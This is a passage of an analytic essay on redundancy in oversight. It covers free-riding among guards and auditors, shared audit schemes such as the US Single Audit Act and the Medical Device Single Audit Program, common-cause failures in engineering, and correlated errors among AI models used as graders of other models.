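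These results depend heavily on the numbers Ghaffarzadegan chose. In the model, managers can supervise ten guards properly, but if they employ twelve, the chance that any one guard is an infiltrator jumps from 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent. Twelve guards would include 0.12 infiltrators on average, which is enough to double the attackers' strength. A milder assumption might have produced no collapse.

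The shirking result also assumes that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 per cent of normal. Twelve guards then do the work of 8.4, which is worse than having ten, but twenty do the work of 11, so the managers can eventually make up the loss by hiring more. Under Sagan's subtraction they never could. Ghaffarzadegan proposes increasing the managers' capacity to supervise as the number of guards grows. With that change, security reaches the desired level even with all three mechanisms at work.

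In the simulation, a formula makes the guards shirk, whereas Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives shirking from self-interest. Each member of a team watches the same system for errors and must put in their own effort to stay vigilant. If everyone misses an error, the system crashes and every member suffers the same punishment. Adding a member makes an error less likely to get past the others, so each member gains less from being careful and takes less care.

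Whether crashes become more common depends on how quickly care becomes expensive. Write p for one member's miss rate and c(p) for the cost of keeping it that low. Cheng proves that a larger team makes a crash less likely only if

|c″(p) × p / c′(p)| > 1.

Extra people improve safety only if each further halving of the miss rate takes more effort than the last. Suppose every halving takes the same effort, and one person working alone would put in enough to miss only 10 per cent of errors. Two people would then each miss about 32 per cent, and three would each miss about 46 per cent. Either way, the team would still miss 10 per cent, so the extra people would not improve safety. If later halvings took less effort than earlier ones, extra people would make crashes more likely.

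Cheng's condition probably holds when auditors can find the obvious faults in an afternoon but need months to find the last few. It may not hold when most of the work comes at the start, such as when an auditor must spend weeks learning how an unfamiliar system works before finding anything. An auditor who expects colleagues to do that learning can save a lot of work by skipping it.

Ting found a similar problem among government agencies. Each may leave the task to the others, so several agencies can be less effective than one. Redundancy can still protect against agencies that have their own aims, but Ting adds that it may be unnecessary if the legislature can take the task away from an agency altogether. The threat of losing the work presumably motivates an agency in some of the ways a rival would. By the same logic, a regulator that can remove a bad auditor needs a second one less.

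The overseers can shirk as well. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative bodies that can each pay to audit the same agency and that share whatever they learn. At some audit costs, they audit less than would be best for them jointly, even though they want the same thing from the agency. At other costs, they audit the right amount. Private rewards, such as publicity for exposing waste, can also give each body a reason to do its own audits.

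Better audit methods can make this free-riding worse. Suppose that uncovering a problem is worth $1 million to each of two regulators, that an audit costs $245,000, and that each audit has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. A second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 per cent. This is worth $250,000 to the regulator that pays for it, which is more than the audit costs, so both regulators audit. If a new method raises each audit's chance of success to 60 per cent, a second audit adds only 24 percentage points, worth $240,000, which is less than it costs. One regulator stops auditing, and the chance of uncovering the problem falls from 75 to 60 per cent. Together the regulators are about $55,000 worse off.

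### From guards to auditors

Auditors can shirk, as can any people who know about one another and find it burdensome to be careful. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites experiments in which people checked automated decisions less often when working in pairs than when working alone. But unlike guards, who succeed or fail as a force, auditors usually report separately, which gives regulators a way to limit shirking.

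In Cheng's model, members of a team free-ride because a colleague's catch saves them from punishment. If each auditor answers for every fault they miss, even when somebody else finds it, a colleague's work no longer protects them. In the example where each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, two such auditors would each still miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss 1 per cent. If a regulator instead split one fixed penalty between them, each would miss about 45 per cent and together they would miss 20 per cent, twice as many as a single auditor. Dilution of responsibility can therefore turn a second audit from a large benefit into a loss. To hold each auditor separately responsible, somebody must also compare their reports, since otherwise most misses would never come to light.

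Reliance is a greater danger for auditors than for guards, because an auditor can copy a colleague's conclusion and a guard on night watch has nothing similar to copy. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) helps explain why this differs from other shared failures. Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and used the service record of airliner engines to distinguish two kinds of related failure. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's, as when parts of a broken engine damage its neighbour. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside both components, such as contaminated fuel, disables them.

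An error that passes from the first auditor's report into the second's is a cascading failure, and a regulator can prevent it by withholding the first report until the second is finished. A false document that the company gives to both auditors is an external cause. Withholding the first report would not help in that case, so at least one auditor has to gather evidence independently. Yellman's distinction supports a moderate view of Sagan's first mechanism, because a designer who knows how two checks could fail together can often guard against it.

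The military side of the argument mostly does not apply to auditors. Ghaffarzadegan reports George Apostolakis's objection that extra guards may not count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. A force that needs twenty people to repel an attack has what Blanken and Lepore call expanded capacity, because it combines everyone's efforts. But one auditor can find a fault alone, so the formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ fits auditors better than the guards it was supposed to describe.

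For the same reason, auditors benefit less from the courage in numbers that Bunn describes. Still, an auditor may be more willing to give bad news to a rich and powerful client if another auditor has found the same fault.

A corrupt auditor is less dangerous than a corrupt guard, who can open the gate and make the whole force useless. An auditor who takes a bribe can't erase a report that a colleague has sent directly to the regulator. But auditors' access can create a different common-mode error. If an AI developer lets outside auditors handle a model that thieves could misuse, each audit firm becomes another place to steal it from. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, four firms have a combined chance of about 4 per cent. Like the risk of engine fires, this risk grows with every firm added, while each additional firm finds fewer new faults. The developer can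 reduce the risk by making all the auditors work on its own secured computers.

The audited company can overcompensate too. Suppose again that a company plans 10 unsafe launches among 1,000 and that each auditor independently misses 20 per cent of them. One auditor lets about 2 unsafe launches through, and two auditors let through 0.4. The second auditor would bring no benefit only if the company became reckless enough to attempt 50 unsafe launches, which seems unlikely when the auditors really are independent. But if the second auditor merely repeats the first one's work, about 2 unsafe launches still get through, and any confidence the company gains from the second audit makes matters worse. Carroll (2004) raises a similar concern in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, he argues that the most important effect of redundancy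 is that it makes people feel safe.

Audited companies also have people like Norman's dedicated workers. An engineer who gets similar questions from four auditors in the same month will sensibly write one set of answers and send it to all of them. This saves a good deal of time, but any mistake in the answers reaches every auditor, and audits that would have drawn on separate evidence now rely on the same source.

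Bunn's proposal to use exercises to measure how the number of overseers affects their performance should be easier with auditors than with guards. Guards would almost certainly notice a mock attack, but auditors reading many files need not know which ones contain planted faults. A regulator could plant the same faults in several sets of records, tell some auditors that they are the only check and others that two more firms will follow, and compare how many faults each group finds.

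## The case for one coordinated audit that many bodies rely on

When an engineer sends the same answers to four auditors, the four audits partly become a single, unplanned audit. Advocates of a shared audit would plan one instead, keeping the many overseers but having one auditor do the work once, to a standard all the overseers accept, with one body responsible for its quality.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued for coordinating agencies with related powers rather than merging them. Congress often creates such overlap, and legislators who dislike it often propose a merger. Mergers are politically difficult and can destroy the separate expertise that made several agencies useful. To coordinate, agencies can write joint rules, as the American environmental and highway safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel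 economy. They can also sign agreements that divide the work, which are quick to make but usually hard to enforce in court. A statute can also require one agency to consult another before it acts.

A joint rule could set the audit criteria, an agreement could settle who examines what, and a duty to consult could require a regulator to check what evidence already exists before ordering more. A federal law that overrode state audit rules for AI would be closer to a merger, since it would remove the state rules instead of coordinating them.

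### One audit for every federal grant

Before 1984, American federal agencies audited their grants to state and local governments one grant at a time. According to GAO's *Single Audit Quality* (2007), auditors of different programmes did not coordinate, so some recipients had many audits in a year while others had none for long periods. Each audit checked whether spending under one grant followed that grant's rules, and was unlikely to reveal a general weakness in how the recipient managed money.

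The Single Audit Act of 1984 replaced separate audits of individual grants with one audit of the whole organisation. According to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024), the requirement applied to any city, charity or other non-federal body that spent at least $750,000 of federal money in a year. The auditor is typically a private firm hired by the recipient, or a state or local audit agency. The auditor examines the accounts, tests the controls over major federal programmes and judges whether the recipient obeyed their rules. The recipient plans how to correct any faults and files the results with a central clearinghouse. Each federal agency then follows up the findings on its own awards.

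Under the U.S. Code's *Relation to other audit requirements*, the single audit replaces any other required financial audit of a recipient's federal awards, and an agency must rely on it as far as it supplies the necessary information. The agency can also demand the auditor's working papers. If it needs more information than the audit provides, it may order another audit, but must avoid duplication and pay the full cost. The eCFR's *Relation to other audit requirements* gives agencies the cheaper option of asking the recipient's auditor to examine a particular programme in depth and paying only for the extra work.

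Many of these audits have been poor. In 2007 a council of federal inspectors general published a review of 208 single audits, sampled from more than 38,000. The council estimated that 48.6 per cent of all single audits were acceptable, 16 per cent were of limited reliability and 35.5 per cent were unacceptable, which generally meant that nobody could rely on the auditor's opinion of at least one major programme. Audits of recipients that spent $50 million or more did better, with 63.5 per cent acceptable. Because these recipients handle so much money, acceptable audits covered about 93 per cent of the federal spending in the sample. GAO still warned that the bad audits could give users a false sense of assurance.

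These percentages don't measure how often auditors missed problems. The most common fault was a lack of written evidence that the auditor had understood or tested the recipient's controls. An auditor who kept poor records may still have reached the right conclusion, and even perfect records don't rule out an overlooked fraud. The review also did not compare single audits with the scattered audits they replaced, so it can't show that sharing made matters worse. It shows only that reliance by many agencies does not guarantee a good audit.

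GAO found in 2024 that no government-wide review of single audit quality had taken place since 2007, although official guidance recommended one every six years. In the accounting profession's own peer reviews for 2022, 32 per cent of the single audits examined fell short of professional standards. Congress made government-wide reviews compulsory in December 2024 through the *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act*. As of mid-February 2026, the White House budget office had given GAO no update on naming an agency to lead one.

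Sharing also created a gap. A city that spends $400,000 from each of two agencies exceeds the $750,000 threshold, but neither agency can see this from its own records. None of the five agencies GAO studied could check the combined total, and the clearinghouse could not identify recipients that should have filed an audit but had not.

An audit achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. Between 2017 and 2021, recipients directly spent $6.97 trillion of federal awards, and GAO linked $1.17 trillion of this to findings that were severe and repeated over several years. It also found 213 problems that auditors had reported by 2015 and that were still unresolved in 2021. A second auditor would probably have reported the same problems, so the money for a second audit would have been better spent on follow-up. Some agencies may not have looked at the findings at all. In an earlier GAO survey,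 *Single Audit*, 22 of 24 agencies used the audits to monitor recipients, but only 11 routinely used the clearinghouse's database, and some staff did not know it existed.

### One factory audit for five regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, the device regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can rely on a single audit, much as aviation authorities rely on one another's certificates. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains how the program works.

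The regulators decide together which audit firms may take part. They assess a firm's head office, observe its audits, and reassess it every year. A manufacturer then chooses and pays any approved firm, and the regulators are not party to the contract. The firm checks the manufacturer's quality system against an international standard and the additional rules of the countries where the manufacturer sells. It grades faults from 1 to 5 and sends the regulators a report in a standard format. The firm does a full audit every three years and partial audits in the two years between.

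The regulators share the evidence but make their own decisions. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections. In *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits*, Mafnas lists several inspections that the agency keeps, including those prompted by a suspected problem and those that check whether a manufacturer has corrected one. Japan may still visit a factory if the report leaves doubts. If a manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection, Brazil does not use the reports on it until it passes a new inspection. These exceptions preserve some redundancy, because a regulator with a reason for doubt can gather evidence itself.

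The regulators piloted the programme from 2014 to 2016. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) found that 88 per cent of 108 sampled audit reports met the programme's rules on format and content, above the target of 70 per cent. Four regulators then judged whether they could base decisions on another sample of 61 reports. Thirty-six of these, or 59 per cent, were usable by all four, below the target of 80 per cent.

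Such a shortfall is predictable when regulators share audits. If four regulators each found 88 per cent of reports usable, and their objections were unrelated, all four would accept only about 60 per cent. In the pilot, three of the four regulators met the target individually. Many of the rejected reports became usable once the audit firm supplied more information, and the programme changed its report template and added guidance. The regulators agreed more easily on how to audit than on what the findings meant, and they dropped a planned test of whether they reached consistent conclusions from the same report because each was applying different criteria.

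The pilot tested whether regulators could use the reports. It did not test whether the auditors found the faults in the factories, because nobody planted faults or sent a second team to repeat the audits. The results therefore support the programme as a way to share evidence, but provide little evidence of its effect on device safety.

Manufacturers were also slow to join. By the end of 2016, 161 sites had taken part, which was half the number the regulators wanted and fewer than 5 per cent of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers with relevant Canadian licences. Canada had already announced that it would replace its own audit scheme with the shared one, and it ended the old scheme in 2019. By January 2026 the programme covered around 7,000 manufacturers (Bouchra, 2026). Companies may like the idea of fewer audits but still wait to join until a regulator makes the shared audit compulsory.

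MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in joining the governing council. Each new member would make a single report more useful but give the auditor more rules to check. The FDA says only that a shared audit will generally take no longer than all the separate audits combined, so sharing one audit among five regulators may not cut the work by four fifths.

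### Three lines inside one company

Companies coordinate their internal checks with the three lines model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the managers who run an activity and control its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who set rules, advise the managers and monitor their work. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board. The board approves the audit plan and can ask for more work, and a regulator may have the power to demand further reviews.

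A company can draw up an assurance map, which lists the main risks and records which line examines each one. A map for an imaginary AI developer might look like this.

| Risk | Managers | Risk team | Internal audit | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model | Limit access | Review access records | Test the controls | Attempt a theft |
| Users get help making a weapon | Build and test safeguards | Rerun the managers' tests | None | Run different tests |
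| Staff misuse an unreleased model | Write rules for staff | None | None | None |

Nobody checks whether staff follow the rules (last row), while the risk team repeats tests that the managers have already run (second row). The company could ask the risk team to monitor staff use instead of repeating those tests. Internal audit could also rely on the risk team's review of access records, after testing a few of the records itself, and spend the time it saves elsewhere.

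An assurance map records whether somebody covers a risk, but not how well. Two filled-in cells may depend on the same faulty access log. The people in the second and third lines may also lack the authority to make managers listen.

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), set up after the scandal over banks' manipulation of the Libor interest rate, concluded that the three lines model had given British banks a false sense of security. The model had blurred responsibilities, and much of the work had become box-ticking. Staff in risk, compliance and internal audit often lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

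An inquiry into failures can't show how banks without the three lines model would have done. But its criticism is a particular problem for advocates of coordination, because the model was supposed to make responsibilities clear. A bank could fill in every cell of its map and still have nobody with both the power and the duty to stop a bad trade.

### Which AI audits to share

The two government schemes share different parts of an audit. Auditors of federal grants gather the evidence and form an opinion on it, and agencies mostly act on their findings. The medical device regulators receive an auditor's conclusions too, but each judges the evidence again under its own law. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues separate three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Several AI regulators could share the work of collecting evidence, which is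 often the most expensive and intrusive task, and still judge the evidence themselves.

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, radio devices and company accounts, to work out who should do each task. They scored each industry on factors such as how much it could harm outsiders, how uncertain its risks were, how hard it was to verify safety and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few large companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and the risks were lower and better understood.

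For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They estimate that the public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

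The comparison describes how existing regimes divide the work, but does not measure which of them catch the most faults. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime will be effective if its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Some of their measures are also rough, such as the number of news search results, which they use to represent public concern. Still, if one public team tests a dangerous model's internals and other regulators rely on its evidence, as they propose, fewer organisations will handle material that thieves could steal. Stein and colleagues do not calculate this advantage.

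Regulators can share evidence only if they agree on what it should contain. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, by Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), proposes a permanent body to produce and update standards for AI audits. They argue that countries and industry groups are producing inconsistent standards that soon become obsolete. For instance, ChatGPT gained new underlying models and new ways of interacting with users within about a year, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what later versions could do. The paper also calls for the board to examine how companies build models and whether their staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished models.

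A board would help with the problem the medical device regulators had when they judged the same reports by different criteria. But if the board's standard omits a danger, every auditor could miss it. Manheim and colleagues also warn that a fixed test loses its value if the developer learns the questions or a model trains on them. A leak would do more damage if every regulator relied on that test than if it were one of several. A board could reduce both problems by requiring auditors to spend part of their time on tests they design themselves.

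A company's internal audit team could gather much of the evidence that other bodies rely on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares audits at three levels. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, which examine who can approve or stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest. These rankings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they suggest which evidence several regulators could safely share for a year and which they would need to renew sooner.

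Major model releases happen about every 110 days, so an annual model audit would cover only one release in three. The paper therefore considers different schedules for different risks. It also favours a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company who hires outside specialists and controls how much sensitive information each one sees. The European code of practice allows this because it does not specify whether insiders or outsiders must provide the assurance.

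Manheim and colleagues are much less hopeful about internal audit, which they think "easily becomes safety-washing", a display of safety that changes little. The two positions are compatible if outsiders rely on the internal team for access and records but not for the final judgement. An internal auditor can examine a control every week, and an outside auditor who visits once a year can then test a sample of that work and report to someone the company doesn't employ.

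### When the shared auditor is wrong

The main objection to a shared audit is that it creates a single point of failure. If five regulators rely on one auditor, all five miss the faults that auditor misses. By the product rule, two independent auditors who each miss 20 per cent of faults together miss 4 per cent, so a shared auditor replacing them could miss no more than 4 per cent to match the pair. Five regulators might be able to pay for such an auditor by pooling their budgets, but the grant audits show that the savings from sharing don't automatically go into quality.

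Relying on one audit also removes a warning sign, because a regulator with a single report cannot compare two auditors' findings. If five regulators read that report and agree, their agreement is no evidence that the report is right.

Defenders of shared audits reply that a regulator can supervise the auditor for much less than the cost of duplicating every audit. The inspectors general examined only about 1 in 185 single audits, but could still estimate the share of acceptable audits to within roughly eight percentage points. A reviewer who reads an auditor's files can see that a test is missing, but may not notice a fault that the auditor overlooked. Watching an audit in progress reveals more, but an auditor will presumably take more care with a regulator in the room.

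A backcheck avoids both problems. In a backcheck, a second team repeats a random sample of audits to test the first auditor. Suppose an audit firm does 400 audits a year, one in ten of them carelessly, and a regulator repeats 20. The chance that at least one careless audit is among the 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰,

or about 88 per cent. The regulator would probably discover that the firm had a problem, although most of the careless audits would escape.

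The penalty for failing a backcheck must reflect the odds of facing one. If the firm saves $10,000 by skipping tests on one audit, and the chance of a backcheck is 1 in 20, the firm still gains on average unless a failed backcheck costs it at least $200,000. Losing its licence to audit could easily cost that much. A field trial with pollution auditors in India offers some support for this approach, because a set of reforms that included backchecks led to more truthful reports.

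A backcheck works only if the second team starts afresh. The eCFR rules on federal grants, however, require additional audits to build on the documents, samples and tests of earlier auditors. This saves money when an agency wants to extend an audit, but an error in the first auditor's sample can carry over into the second audit. A shared scheme for AI would need to exempt backchecks from any such rule.

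The last safeguard is each regulator's right to do its own audit when it has doubts. Both government schemes preserve this right, but an American agency that uses it must pay for the whole audit, while every other agency that funds the same recipient can benefit from the findings. Each agency therefore has a reason to wait for another to act, as in Gailmard's model of two legislative bodies. A fund to which all the relying bodies contribute would weaken that incentive.

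Regulators could also agree in advance on when to stop relying on a shared audit. Brazil already has such a rule for manufacturers and stops using their shared reports after a failed inspection. An AI scheme could apply the same rule to auditors. If a backcheck found that an audit firm had missed a serious fault, regulators would stop relying on the firm's other reports until someone else had re-examined the companies they covered.

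## Do auditors miss the same things?

The value of a second audit, including a backcheck meant to expose a bad first one, depends on whether it finds faults the first missed. Two auditors who each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but anywhere from none to 20 per cent if they are not. Engineers have argued for half a century about how often separate checks are independent, and most of the evidence comes from machines and software.

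### Backups that failed together

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash, which clogged them. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the aviation industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses this flight and others to show how calculations based on redundancy can mislead.

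Seven years later, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two remaining engines gave enough thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems and the crew lost normal control. Each system had its own pumps and fluid reservoir, and the designers had used different kinds of power source. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to a backup computer running the same software, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

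The remedy for such common-cause failures depends on the cause. Different software in the backup computer might have saved Ariane 5, but a different make of jet engine would probably have failed in the ash too. Downer similarly notes that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to swallow 4-pound birds, whatever its design.

People can also link safeguards that have no physical connection. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each. In an audit, an engineer who sends every auditor the same answers links the auditors in the same way.

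Downer doubts that separate teams will differ enough if left to themselves. Designers with similar training tend to produce similar designs when given the same description of a problem. A manager can order them to differ, but only in ways that somebody has thought to specify. Using different inputs helps more, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Auditors can do this by reading records, interviewing staff and attacking a system. Road tests, for example, exposed Volkswagen's diesel cheating after its cars had passed in the laboratory. Some dependence remains even then, because a company that knows when its auditors are coming can tidy up for all of them.

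### Misses with a common cause

Reliability engineers often represent such failures with the beta-factor model. Suppose each auditor misses a share q of faults, and a share β of those misses has a cause that affects every auditor. A second auditor does nothing about the common-cause misses, βq. The remaining misses are independent, so the product rule applies to them. Together, two auditors miss about

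βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The table gives the joint miss rate when each auditor alone misses 20 per cent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two auditors | Three auditors | Four auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

A second auditor is worth having in every row. But if even a tenth of misses have a common cause, adding auditors cannot bring the joint miss rate below 2 per cent, and a fourth auditor finds very little new.

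Nuclear engineers met this limit early. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, analysed an engineer named Epler's figures for the channels that detect trouble in a reactor. He assumed that each channel fails by chance about once in ten years, that a shared cause disables all of them about once in a hundred years, and that staff test them roughly every five weeks. Between tests, the probability that every channel fails by chance is 1 in 10,000 with two channels and 1 in 100 million with four. The probability that a shared cause disables them all is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so the two extra channels are nearly useless.

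Apostolakis admitted that engineers would have to estimate the rate of common-cause failures largely by judgement. Records from similar plants help, but the next multiple failure may be of a kind nobody has seen. β among auditors also has to be estimated largely by judgement, because nobody can calculate it from their reports.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

The beta-factor model requires a shared cause of failure, such as a misleading document. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that failures in separately written programs can coincide even when the teams exchange no information. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the idea to people who look for faults, as auditors do.

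Let θ be the probability that an auditor of a given kind misses a particular fault. Some faults are harder than others, so θ varies. If two such auditors work separately, both miss that fault with probability θ². Averaged over all faults, their joint miss rate is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product rule. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, so two auditors of the same kind almost always do worse together than the product rule predicts.

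Suppose a company has 1,000 easy faults and 1,000 hard ones, and an auditor misses 5 per cent of the easy faults and 35 per cent of the hard ones, or 20 per cent overall. The first auditor misses 50 easy faults and 350 hard ones. A second auditor with the same miss rates then misses 5 per cent of the 50 and 35 per cent of the 350, leaving 125 faults, or 6.25 per cent of the total. If the two auditors' misses were independent, 80 faults would remain, or 4 per cent.

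The second auditor is no worse than the first, but misses 31 per cent of the problems the first one missed, because most of them are hard to find. An outside auditor has the same difficulty when a company's own staff have already fixed the obvious problems.

Differences in difficulty also distort the estimate made by comparing two auditors' lists. These two auditors would find 1,600 faults each, with 1,325 on both lists. The usual calculation then puts the total at about 1,932, which implies that about 57 faults remain undiscovered, when the true number is 125.

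Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The joint miss rate becomes the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. This covariance can be negative, which makes the joint miss rate lower than the product alone.

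Suppose the second auditor in the example uses a method with the opposite strengths and misses 35 per cent of the easy faults and 5 per cent of the hard ones. Of the faults the first auditor missed, the second misses 17.5 of the 50 easy ones and 17.5 of the 350 hard ones. Together they miss 35 faults, or 1.75 per cent, which is less than half the rate expected if their misses were independent. Three auditors of the first kind would miss 43 faults, more than these two miss.

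A second auditor can be much worse than the first and still be the better choice, so a company that hires on overall track record can pick the wrong one. Suppose one candidate misses 60 per cent of the easy faults but only 10 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 35 per cent. Paired with the original auditor, this candidate leaves 65 faults undiscovered, compared with 125 for a candidate who is better on average but has the same weaknesses as the original.

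Combining two methods can work better than repeating one, even if their strengths aren't perfectly opposite, which is probably rare. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if applying either method twice would do equally well, applying each once does better, unless every problem is exactly as hard for one method as for the other. This holds even when problems that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other (positive covariance).

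### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Some software engineers hoped to get independence by keeping teams apart. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same job, and the computer takes the majority answer, much as von Neumann's machines did. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

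Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students all had the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

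Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed about 1 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two angles that would show it. Students on both coasts made the same mistakes and gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's model well. Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing may remove one-off mistakes and leave the common ones, which the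 last person to check the work may also miss.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, calling the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA study their critics cited had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, who clearly had the stronger case on that narrow question.

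Whether N-version programming is worthwhile is a separate question, and they never said it was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on average 70 times in 100,000, and a vote among three failed about 4 times in 100,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress this improvement in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), but people who cite the experiment against diversity tend to leave it out. The paper adds that the improvement is only an average, since some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

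Knight and Leveson's counts also show that a second program, picked at random, would have failed on only about 2 per cent of the tests that the first failed. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.05 per cent. The second program would therefore have been a useful backup, but multiplying the two failure rates to prove the system safe would have understated the chance of both failing by a factor of more than thirty.

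The product rule's error is smaller where failures are common. In the example with easy and hard faults, the true joint miss rate was about one and a half times the product rule's figure. Auditors who miss a fifth of all faults are closer to that case than to the students' programs, so the product rule may be a tolerable first guess for a second auditor, though it becomes less reliable for a third and less still for a fourth.

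Cost used to limit this kind of work, because N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The students at least had different teachers and textbooks, whereas AI models may have learned from much the same text.

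### What AI auditors share

Assessors of AI models often start with the same public test sets, and so share any gaps in them. They may also depend on the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Published accounts rarely give the exact conditions of a company's tests or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Assessors who get deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the company can strongly influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. If a company steers every assessor away from the same weak spot, it creates a common cause of failure, even if the assessors never speak to one another. If the company also pays them all, each has the same reason to be lenient.

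Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to give to auditors directly. This would protect secrets, but auditors who read the same summary would all miss whatever it leaves out, so at least one of them would need to see some of the originals.

A shared grader is easier to overlook. An auditor who puts thousands of questions to a model can't read every answer, so another AI model may grade them. Two audit firms could write different questions and still use the same grader. If the grader's mistakes account for a quarter of each firm's misses, the firms are in the 25 per cent row of the table above, where two auditors together miss 7.3 per cent of faults and a fourth auditor catches almost nothing new. Using two different graders would help, as long as they made different mistakes.

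Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection.

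These percentages describe only cases where both models are wrong. They don't measure how often that happens, so they are not joint miss rates. They matter most to an auditor who treats agreement between two graders as a sign that the grade is right.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Part of that gap presumably reflects correct agreement about who was qualified, so the gap overstates the models' shared error.

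Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arose because accurate models resemble each other, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41.

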